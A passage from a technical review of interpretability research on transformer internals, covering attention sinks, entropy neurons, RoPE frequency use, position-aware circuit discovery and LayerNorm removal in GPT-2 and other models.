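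To test each step, Ran-Milo and colleagues used 300 passages of ordinary language, math and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, they measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a passage gave to the first position. In the unmodified model, those tokens gave it 56 percent of their attention.

| Intervention | Share of the sink left |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 3.0% |
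| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 6.2% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 50.3% |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 100.0% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 99.7% |

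The sink clearly depends on the position signal after the MLP has processed it, and the identity of the first token hardly matters. The evidence for the rest of the circuit is weaker. Almost half of the sink remains without the query bias, and about two-thirds remains without the key weights for the three coordinates, so other routes must contribute. One candidate is a component that all the ordinary queries share, which would work like a second bias. Another limitation is that skipping every MLP affects much more than the position signal.

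The surviving sink may help explain why zeroing massive activations barely degrades GPT-2's performance. If heads can still identify the first position by other means, they can still direct surplus attention to it.

The circuit is specific to this kind of model. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLPs or without position encodings. They conclude that models learn to form sinks with whatever components they have. Their measurements show how GPT-2 produces its sink, but not what the model uses it for.

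### Constant parts and input-dependent switching

A sink's score sets a threshold for its head, much as a fixed bias determines which inputs activate a neuron. The sink therefore matters for explaining the head, even though its key and value barely change from one text to the next and a circuit diagram doesn't normally give a node to every bias term.

The gate $g$ depends on the text. It opens when an ordinary token's score rises above the sink's, even though the sink's key and value stay the same. A head that switches in response to its input in this way is performing computation in the ordinary sense.

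Real models seem to use this switching. The evidence includes the head in Llama 2 7B that matters on code but not on Wikipedia, and the difference between skipping heads token by token and removing them from whole inputs. The zero-versus-mean experiment provides little evidence about switching, because the queries and the other keys can still open and close the gate when a massive activation is set to its mean. A more direct test would hold each head's $g$ at its average, let $u$ vary, and measure the loss.

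## Ablation experiments on the final normalization layer and model confidence

Researchers have tested the final normalization layer by varying one part of a mechanism while holding another fixed, a kind of test that attention sinks still lack. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, ablated single neurons and measured the effect twice, once with the final normalization denominator free to change and once with it frozen. Ablating some neurons had a large effect when the denominator was free to change and very little when it was frozen. These neurons change the model's confidence but seldom change which token it ranks first.

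### Large weights with little direct effect

The neurons are in the last MLP, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them. Each neuron writes a fixed vector $w$, its output weights, multiplied by its current activation. We would expect such a neuron to work by raising the scores of some tokens relative to others. To find neurons that hardly do this, Stolfo and colleagues compared $w$ with the unembedding vector $u_t$ of every token $t$ in the vocabulary and computed

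$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w)=\mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{\|u_t\|\,\|w\|}\right).$$

If the variance of a neuron's effect across token scores is close to zero, the neuron shifts all the scores by roughly the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shared shift.

In GPT-2 small, a few neurons have very low variance and unusually long output vectors. This is puzzling because weight decay should have shrunk a long vector that did nothing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found that raising the activation of such neurons changes the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. The paper named them entropy neurons.

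### Changing confidence through the norm

A model with three coordinates and two tokens can show how they work. The two tokens' scores are the first two coordinates after RMSNorm with a gain of 1, so the unembedding ignores the third. Suppose the residual stream is $(2,1,0)$ and a neuron then adds 4 to the third coordinate.

| | Residual stream | Denominator | Score gap | Probability of first token |
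| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the neuron writes | (2, 1, 0) | 1.29 | 0.775 | 0.68 |
| After, denominator free | (2, 1, 4) | 2.65 | 0.378 | 0.59 |
| After, denominator frozen | (2, 1, 4) | 1.29 | 0.775 | 0.68 |

The neuron makes the model less confident without changing the ranking of the tokens. It has the same effect as dividing both scores by 2.05, as a higher sampling temperature would. An attribution method that freezes the normalization denominator would report no effect.

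The same neuron can also raise confidence. If the stream were $(2,1,-4)$, adding 4 to the third coordinate would shorten it and raise the probability from 0.59 to 0.68. This may explain why, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, one GPT-2 neuron lowered both the denominator and the entropy, and why a higher activation of an ordinary entropy neuron sometimes lowered the entropy too.

In GPT-2, a larger denominator in the final LayerNorm can slightly change the ranking of tokens by score, because LayerNorm adds its bias after the division. The larger denominator shrinks the rest of each token's score but not the part that comes from the bias.

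### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

A real model can use this mechanism only if its unembedding mostly ignores some direction, like the third coordinate in the example. GPT-2 small turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 scores, so every direction could affect the output. Stolfo and colleagues checked whether every direction does, using a singular value decomposition, which splits the residual stream into perpendicular directions and gives the factor by which the unembedding scales each one. These factors drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop, which they call an effective null space.

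Dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, may help create this space. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had smaller factors than an otherwise identical version trained without it, especially for the last ten or so directions. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't rule out entropy neurons in models trained without dropout.

### The free-versus-frozen test

The test replaces a neuron's activation $n$ with its average $\bar n$, which changes the final residual stream from $x$ to

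$$x'=x+(\bar n-n)\,w.$$

The researchers then calculated the model's loss in two ways, with the denominator of $x'$ and with the original denominator of $x$. The average absolute change in loss is the neuron's total effect (TE) in the first calculation and its direct effect (DE) in the second. The share of the effect that passes through normalization is

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

In the three-coordinate example, this share is 1.

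Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the same layer, using 25,600 tokens of web text. Total and direct effects were about equal for the random neurons, but the entropy neurons' total effect was much larger than their direct effect, which was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. The neurons with the most output in the near-null space also had the largest share of their effect passing through normalization.

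Llama 2 7B has a similar group of neurons, which write mainly to the 40 least amplified of its 4,096 directions. Ablating these neurons changed the entropy considerably but rarely changed the model's top prediction.

Normalization accounts for about 80 percent of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Gemma 2B and the Pythia models tested, so most of the effect in those models is direct. Retraining supports the GPT-2 result, since Baroni and colleagues found that ablating such neurons has no effect once LayerNorm is removed.

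### When entropy neurons act

Neuron 2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, acts as a hedge against confident errors. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average value and compared the loss token by token. With the cap, the model did slightly better where it was right and much worse where it was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activation kept the loss from spiking.

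Such a hedge can reduce average loss even if errors are rare. For example, lowering the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 and scaling up all the others fivefold raises the loss by 0.04 when the top token is correct and lowers it by 1.61 when it isn't. Average loss therefore falls if the top token is wrong more than about 2.5 percent of the time.

Repeated text is a good place to look for hedging, because induction heads find the earlier copy and the model assigns very high probability to the next token. When the researchers repeated 100 tokens of web text, four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially during the second copy. Holding neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent. The reduction was at most 20 percent in ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, so the results from artificial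 sequences probably overstate the neuron's role in ordinary text.

To test whether induction heads drive the neuron, the researchers switched off individual heads by making them attend only to the first token. Switching off one induction head in layer 5 lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. But when they replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation was still about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mainly to repetition itself, and much less to which token comes next. The signal probably reaches the neuron indirectly, because the strongest direct inputs to most of the entropy neurons came from later MLPs and a head in the last layer.

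### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its predictions toward the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this in Pythia-410M, and similar ones in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The test for them resembles the free-versus-frozen test, but it holds fixed the part of the scores that follows token frequency.

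Pythia-410M on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Neuron 417 in its last layer, a token-frequency neuron, suppresses these tokens and so brings the output closer to the frequency distribution. On repeated text the neuron's role reverses, and limiting its activation there makes the model less confident. Direct logit attribution can detect token-frequency neurons because they act on the logits themselves.

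### Direct effects of the near-null space

Writing to the unembedding's "null space" can do more than change the norm. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten base models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. With the final normalization layer's denominator frozen, Xu altered the final residual stream within the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and compared the results with random changes of the same length. The changes in the least amplified directions moved the scores less overall, but on average they affected the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

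An average over the whole vocabulary can hide a difference between the few tokens that matter. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 0.5, and a change raises the score of "cup" by 0.5, lowers that of "glass" by 0.5 and leaves the scores of 50,000 other tokens unchanged. The variance of the score changes is only about 0.00001, but the probability of "cup" rises to 0.73. Xu found that the least amplified directions contain a large share of the difference between the model's two most likely tokens.

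This weakens LogitVar as a test of whether a neuron is harmless to the ranking, since it also counts every token equally. It doesn't undermine the free-versus-frozen results, because those measure the direct effect on the loss. Xu's band of directions is wider than the space that Stolfo and colleagues used, which was between 1 and 2 percent of the total. The extra loss also varies a lot between documents, and a tenth of them account for most of it. Still, Xu's result offers a plausible explanation for why most of the entropy neurons' effect is direct in the Pythia family, which includes seven of the ten models.

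### Larger and instruction-tuned models

Experiments comparing free and frozen normalization cover models only up to 7 billion parameters. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used weights to identify likely entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, but did not measure how much of these neurons' effect passes through normalization. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so the original puzzle only partly applies to that model.

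Tighidet and colleagues tested whether ablating entropy neurons makes a model copy false statements from its prompt more often. They used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Among answers from Llama 3 8B that had matched neither the prompt nor the learned fact, 6.2 percent switched to copying, compared with 0.2 percent when they ablated random neurons. But answers that had matched the learned fact switched no more often than with random neurons (0.5 against 0.9 percent), and only 0.5 percent of all answers changed category. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The results support this, but the effect is small and occurs mostly in answers that were already wrong.

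The link to copying could matter for detecting hallucinations, since some detectors treat high entropy as a warning sign. *INTRYGUE* (2026) found that, in models that answer questions from supplied documents, most entropy neurons were more active when induction heads attended less to the attention sink, that is, when the heads were copying. Ablating the top 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of generated answers, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. Entropy neurons may therefore make a model look less certain when it correctly copies an answer from a document, which could trigger a false alarm.

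Instruction-tuned models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that reinforcement learning can damage calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right), because under its theory, only ordinary next-token training should produce good calibration. Changes in entropy neurons could be another cause. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and found largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights. They conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. The evidence doesn't establish this, because training can change how strongly a neuron activates without changing its output weights. Running the free-versus-frozen test on both versions of a model would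 settle whether these neurons contribute to the difference.

Calibration also involves more than the last layer. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) reads off Phi-2's predictions after each layer on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy leveled off by about layer 26, while calibration got worse until around layer 28 and then improved through layer 31. Deleting the 5 to 15 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least had only small and inconsistent effects on calibration. This deletion happens after normalization, so it doesn't test the main way entropy neurons affect confidence, which is through the normalization denominator. In the three-coordinate example, it would remove a coordinate that the unembedding already ignores, and the 4 would still enlarge the denominator.

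Joshi and colleagues also found a direction, mostly outside the near-null space, that improves Phi-2's calibration when added to the residual stream, but this did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. *Role-Sensitive Neurons* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes another set, about 0.5 percent of all neurons, that controls whether a model answers or abstains. Amplifying these neurons in models that lacked the relevant knowledge made them certain without good reason. Entropy neurons are thus one of several influences on confidence, and it is still unknown how much a model's calibration depends on them, particularly after instruction tuning.

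## Experiments on how position is encoded and used

RoPE has no trained weights. It rotates every query and key on the same fixed schedule, so training can change the effect of position only by changing the queries and keys. Most experiments on RoPE therefore measure which rotating pairs of dimensions hold large values, and test what a model can no longer do when those values change.

### How far the pairs rotate

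The table shows how far a query pair turns relative to a key pair at two distances in the standard setting, where rotation speeds range from 1 to about 1/10,000 radian per token.

| Distance between tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.6 full turns | 0.06 degrees |
| 10,000 | 1,592 full turns | 57 degrees |

At the fastest rotation speed, a query pair and a key pair of length 1 that are identical before rotation add −0.84 to the attention score when they are 10 tokens apart and about 0 when they are 11 apart. At the slowest speed, they still add 0.54 when they are 10,000 tokens apart.

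### Frequency use in Gemma 7B

Each head in Google's Gemma 7B has 128 pairs, and Barbero and colleagues measured which ones the model relies on. A pair's contribution to the attention score is at most the length of its query part times the length of its key part, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs had much longer query and key parts on average in every layer, and the model made noticeable use of the fast pairs mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these findings.

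The lengths give only an upper limit on how much each pair can add to the score, because two long vectors at right angles add nothing. It takes an ablation to show which pairs matter.

Barbero and colleagues argue that RoPE makes attention fade with distance only in special cases, such as when all queries and keys are the same constant vector. This challenges a common explanation of RoPE's success, which attributes it to that fading. For random queries and keys, the expected attention score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any nonzero query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance.

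### Heads that attend by position

Two heads in Gemma's first layer stood out for their use of fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, whatever the words are. Barbero and colleagues show how RoPE makes such a head possible. Give every token the same key, and make the query a copy of that key turned by one token's worth of rotation. At distance $m$, the score is then

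$$\sum_n \|k^{(n)}\|^2\cos\big((m-1)\,g_n\big),$$

where $k^{(n)}$ is the part of the key in pair $n$ and $g_n$ is that pair's speed. Every term reaches its maximum at $m=1$, the previous token.

With only the fastest pair, set to length 1, the score is 1 at the previous token, 0.54 at the tokens on either side of it, and 0.96 at a distance of seven, where the pair has almost completed a turn. Adding other fast pairs with slightly different speeds removes this near-tie because they complete their turns at different distances. The slowest pair is useless here because its cosine falls by only about five billionths from one token to the next. The squared length in the formula would have to be about 200 million to produce a score gap of 1.

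Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without position encoding can't form these patterns, since repeated tokens give it identical keys. The proof applies most directly to the first layer. Deeper layers can also get position from the variance of activations.

Evidence from other models supports the link between fast pairs and position. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) computed how strongly each head's weights use the direction of rotation. In Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and a Llama model, this measure correlated with how much a head attends to the previous token, with coefficients of 0.42 to 0.53. The correlation was not significant in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which use learned position vectors instead of rotation.

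*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) shuffled tokens to see whether a head's attention followed the token or stayed at the position. It also examined each frequency separately and found that attention tended to stay at the position for high frequencies and follow the token for low ones.

### Slow pairs and content

In many Gemma heads, a few slow pairs are far longer than the rest. Barbero and colleagues conjecture that these bands carry information about meaning. One head they examine combines a slow band with fast pairs. In "I'm", which is split into "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head attends from "m" to the apostrophe. When the previous token isn't an apostrophe, it attends to the start token. Barbero and colleagues believe that the fast pairs detect an apostrophe exactly one token back, while the slow band keeps attention on the start token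 the rest of the time. If so, this head's attention sink also depends on RoPE, through a match that must hold at any distance.

Ablations on retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text, give more direct evidence about slow pairs. Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that fast pairs are of little use for retrieval over long distances, because the target may be any number of tokens away and so a fast pair may be at any angle. Bayram (2026) reports in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* that Chiang and Yogatama also found that masking slow coordinates in retrieval heads sharply reduced accuracy on questions about long documents, while masking fast ones did not.

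Bayram repeated the test with more controls. The models had to recall a random five-character code hidden in a long passage from old books. Masking the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B cut accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 coordinates in retrieval heads cut accuracy to 18 percent, while zeroing 32 random coordinates left it at 98 percent. Zeroing the 32 slowest coordinates in other heads from the same layers had no effect. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

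Bayram also found that a coordinate's frequency was a better guide than the size of its query weights to whether it is needed for retrieval. This is a reason to be cautious about conclusions based on lengths alone, although Barbero and colleagues measured activations, which are not quite the same as weights.

### Very large values in queries and keys

Some query and key coordinates are large at nearly every token. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) called a coordinate massive if the norm of its values across all the tokens of a text was more than five times the average for its head. These values differ from the massive activations in the residual stream, which occur at only a few tokens. The massive query and key values appear from the first layer, mostly in slow pairs, and in similar coordinates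 across different heads. The value vectors have no such pattern.

To test what these values do, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest coordinate in each head with the average over the whole query or key tensor. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the answer. The table gives accuracy before and after, in percent. In GSM8K the model solves math word problems, in the passkey task it finds a number hidden in filler text, and in IMDB it judges whether a film review is positive. The last two columns test recall of facts the model learned in training.

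| Model | GSM8K | Passkey (shortest prompts) | IMDB | Cities | Sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 100 → 2 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 91.0 → 73.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 100 → 9 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 95.0 → 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 100 → 9 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the large values are crucial for using information in the prompt and much less important for recalling stored facts. The passkey results fit this conclusion well. The IMDB results are harder to interpret. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50 percent, so a model that scores 2 percent is probably not giving usable answers. In at least Llama 3 8B, the text generated on IMDB also became highly repetitive. Some of the gap between the two kinds of task may therefore come from general damage to the model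 that shows up more on long prompts and long answers.

A test with false context avoids part of this problem. One prompt stated that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Unmodified Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were right about half the time. Disrupting the large values raised their accuracy significantly above chance, apparently because the models ignored the false statement and used what they had learned in training.

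The control in these experiments is weak. Replacing the smallest values with averages did almost no harm, but it also changed the queries and keys much less than replacing the largest ones did.

Jin and colleagues attribute the large values to RoPE. They found these values in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other models with RoPE, but not in GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo or Jamba, which lack it. However, these model families also differ in other ways. The values look much the same before and after the rotation, so the rotation doesn't create them directly. If RoPE is the cause, it must act through training, by making slowly rotating pairs of dimensions a better place to store content.

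*Massive Activations in DroPE* (Africa, 2026) compares Llama 2 7B with a version modified by DroPE, a method that removes RoPE from a trained model and then trains the model further to adapt. The modified model had 39 percent fewer large query values and 11 percent fewer large key values. Disrupting the remaining large values left its passkey accuracy unchanged at 60 percent, whereas disrupting the large values in the original model reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero. The passkey test used only 20 prompts, but the result suggests that a model can retrieve information from its context without depending on these values. Their importance in the original model may reflect how it learned to work with RoPE.

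### What goes wrong in long contexts

Even the slowest pair eventually turns too far to preserve the score of a perfect match. At 8,192 tokens, Gemma 7B's context length, it has turned by about 0.8 radians in the standard setting, so a perfect match contributes only 68 percent of its original score. At about 15,700 tokens, the match contributes nothing. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't keep nearly all its attention on a target once the context is long enough, because some other position will eventually rotate into alignment. A real head has many pairs, so the theorem shows a risk but doesn't give the length at which a real model fails. Raising the constant that sets the rotation speeds, as Llama 3 does, delays the problem. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (Liu, 2026) derives minimum values for this constant and finds that deeper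 models need larger ones.

Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.441, compared with 4.463 for ordinary RoPE and 4.859 with no position encoding. But stopping the fastest quarter instead gave 4.459, so stopping the slow pairs was only slightly better than stopping the fast ones. The models had a context of only 8,000 tokens, which is too short to test the argument about long contexts.

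*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces long-context failures to the attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, the keys in a head form one tight cluster and the queries form another, and the average dot product between keys and queries is negative. The first token's key vector is very short, so its score is close to zero, which is higher than most of the other scores. On inputs longer than those in training, RoPE's rotations spread out the two clusters until they overlap, and some ordinary keys get high scores by accident.

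A few such accidents are enough to draw most of the attention away from the sink. If the sink has a score of 0 and 1,000 ordinary tokens have scores of −10, the sink receives 96 percent of the attention. If ten of those tokens rise to 2, its share falls to about 1 percent. A head that should have been inactive then adds the content of those ten tokens to the residual stream. Wertheimer and colleagues tested a remedy in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They rotated some coordinates quickly and left the rest unrotated, and the models handled longer inputs better. This supports their explanation, but the change affects content matching as well as the sink.

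Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a trade-off between two kinds of failure. In semantic reversal, a change of distance alone makes a head prefer the wrong token. Suppose the relevant token's lead over a distractor at the same distance $m$ is

$$D(m)=0.5+0.8\cos m,$$

where the 0.5 comes from slow pairs and the cosine from the fastest. The lead is 1.3 at distance zero and −0.29 at distance three, so the distractor wins there. Halving the fast part to 0.4 prevents any reversal, but it also halves the difference between neighboring positions. If that difference becomes too small, the result is the other failure, positional insensitivity.

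Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed comparison between two keys can't avoid both reversal and insensitivity beyond some context length. A model may still avoid them by dividing the work between heads. Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversal and retrieval tasks mainly from insensitivity. Rescaling the fast pairs, without further training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama 3.1 8B, though typical gains may be much smaller. Bayram found that retrieval depends on slow pairs, which may seem to conflict with the finding that it suffers from insensitivity. One possible explanation is that a model needs slow pairs to find the right passage and fast ones to pick out the exact token within it.

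Changing all heads in the same way can cause new errors. One method of extending a model's context slows the rotation of every pair by the same factor. Halving the speeds makes the previous-token head described above attend two tokens back, because it now takes two tokens of distance to make up the angle built into the head's query. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports this kind of drift and proposes separate frequencies and scaling for each head. A circuit traced on short prompts may therefore not describe the same model after context extension, even if its components are unchanged.

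### Components that matter at only some positions

A circuit diagram can also leave out position in a simpler way, by giving each head or MLP one node for the whole prompt. Many automatic methods do this. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the importance of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

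$$g(e)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^\top\nabla_v M.$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the clean prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the answer score $M$ at the input of $v$. Researchers usually sum these estimates over all positions.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show two problems with summing an edge's scores across positions. The first is that positive and negative scores cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. The second is that an edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions. They measured both effects on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Cancellation replaced 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges, compared with 3.9 percent when switching to a different sample of prompts.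 The second effect replaced 17.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for a different sample.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each component a separate node at every position. It scores edges within a position with the formula above. For an edge between positions, PEAP replaces one query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there. The recalculation includes the softmax, so PEAP can detect effects on where a head attends. Attribution graphs that freeze attention miss these effects. To build the circuit, PEAP starts from the output at the last token and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far.

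When prompts differ in length, the fifth token of one may have no counterpart in another, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labeled spans, which they call a schema. For example, the label "subject" might cover the word "war" in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. PEAP adds up the edge scores within spans and averages them over prompts. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write and apply the schema. When it also received the tokens that most affected the studied model's answer, the circuits improved and were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

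Haklay and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by how often it gives the same top token as the full model. On the year task in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also much smaller on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama 3 8B. In that test, the model often links "she" to the nurse when the sentence shows that she is the doctor.

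Position-aware circuits are smaller partly because of how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. The smaller circuit is also more useful in practice because it shows where each component matters. The method still requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyze indirect object prompts that begin "When Mary and John" separately from those that begin "When John and Mary". A position-aware circuit also has no node for RoPE, so it shows at which tokens a head matters but not how the rotations direct the head there. Explaining that requires a method that includes the rotations when it breaks down the attention score.

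## Training experiments that remove normalization, sinks or massive activations

Ablating part of a trained model can hurt performance simply because the other weights have adapted to that part. Retraining without the part is a stronger test of whether a model needs it, because the other weights can adjust. If the retrained model performs equally well, the part isn't necessary for that performance, although the original model may still have used it.

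### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisor in LayerNorm, the standard deviation of each vector, with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over many tokens. This makes the layer linear:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

They did this to every LayerNorm in four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, while fine-tuning them on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Heimersheim had already done it for GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024).

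Replacing all the LayerNorms at once breaks the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time. In GPT-2 small, they replaced the LayerNorm before the first MLP at training step 20 and moved on to the next MLP every two steps. They split each attention block's LayerNorm in two because this made training more stable, and started replacing the ones for queries and keys at step 44 and the ones for values at step 68. They replaced the final LayerNorm at step 104 and stopped training at step 300. Each step used about half a million tokens, so training used about 157 million in total. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters but needed only 800 steps.

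A fixed divisor suits tokens of average length but not the first token, whose vector is much longer. Baroni and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that pushes all tokens toward the same standard deviation just before the final LayerNorm:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{aux}}=\lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2\big].$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average over all tokens except the first one and end-of-text markers. An earlier version of the procedure, without this term, did not scale to the largest models.

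Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the layers together instead. Leaving out gains and biases, each layer computes

$$g\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)+(1-g)\,c\,h,$$

where $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training and the constant $c$ makes the two terms match as closely as possible at the start. The table compares the prediction loss of both methods on OpenWebText with that of models fine-tuned in the usual way.

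| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed (Baroni and colleagues) | All removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) | All but the final one removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

Under the first method, GPT-2 small gives the correct next token about 6.5 percent less probability on a geometric average, and GPT-2 XL about 2.5 percent less. Baroni and colleagues found that further fine-tuning did not close the gap, and concluded that LayerNorm gives a small but lasting benefit. But the second method removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 Large without raising the loss, so part of the gap may come from the removal procedure.

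But on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the fine-tuned control. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused the high average. They contain characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that OpenWebText lacks, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million. The final normalization would have prevented this, because it gives the vector a nearly fixed length, which limits the scores. Kanavalau and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL also has no normalization, but its average loss on the Pile was 2.65.

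### Attribution without a normalization denominator

Direct logit attribution freezes the final denominator. Measuring a head's true direct effect requires subtracting its output from the final residual stream and normalizing again, which changes the denominator. Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the score of the correct next token on 1,000 text sequences. The average error was 49 percent of the average size of the true effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 66 percent. The error was 58 percent in the control model, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm, and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm, because that model's path from the residual stream to the scores is linear.

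An error of 49 percent is large, but it applies to one token's raw score. Anything that raises all scores equally cancels in the softmax, so the error could be larger or smaller for the difference between two tokens' scores, which circuit studies often use.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although Nanda had traced the method's poor estimates for late residual-stream vectors to LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. The estimates were about as inaccurate as in the fine-tuned control, with an average improvement of −0.026 and a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Softmax attention and the MLPs are therefore enough to cause errors of this size. LayerNorm may still have contributed to the errors in the original model, but removing it does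 little to make gradient estimates more accurate.

### Sinks and confidence after removal

In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much like the vectors of other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. A likely reason is that, with a fixed divisor, a vector seven times as long makes the input to every later block seven times as large.

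Most of the attention sinks remained. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Most of these heads can therefore attend strongly to the first token without an unusually long vector. This fits Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that the sink in GPT-2 small depends only partly on massive activations.
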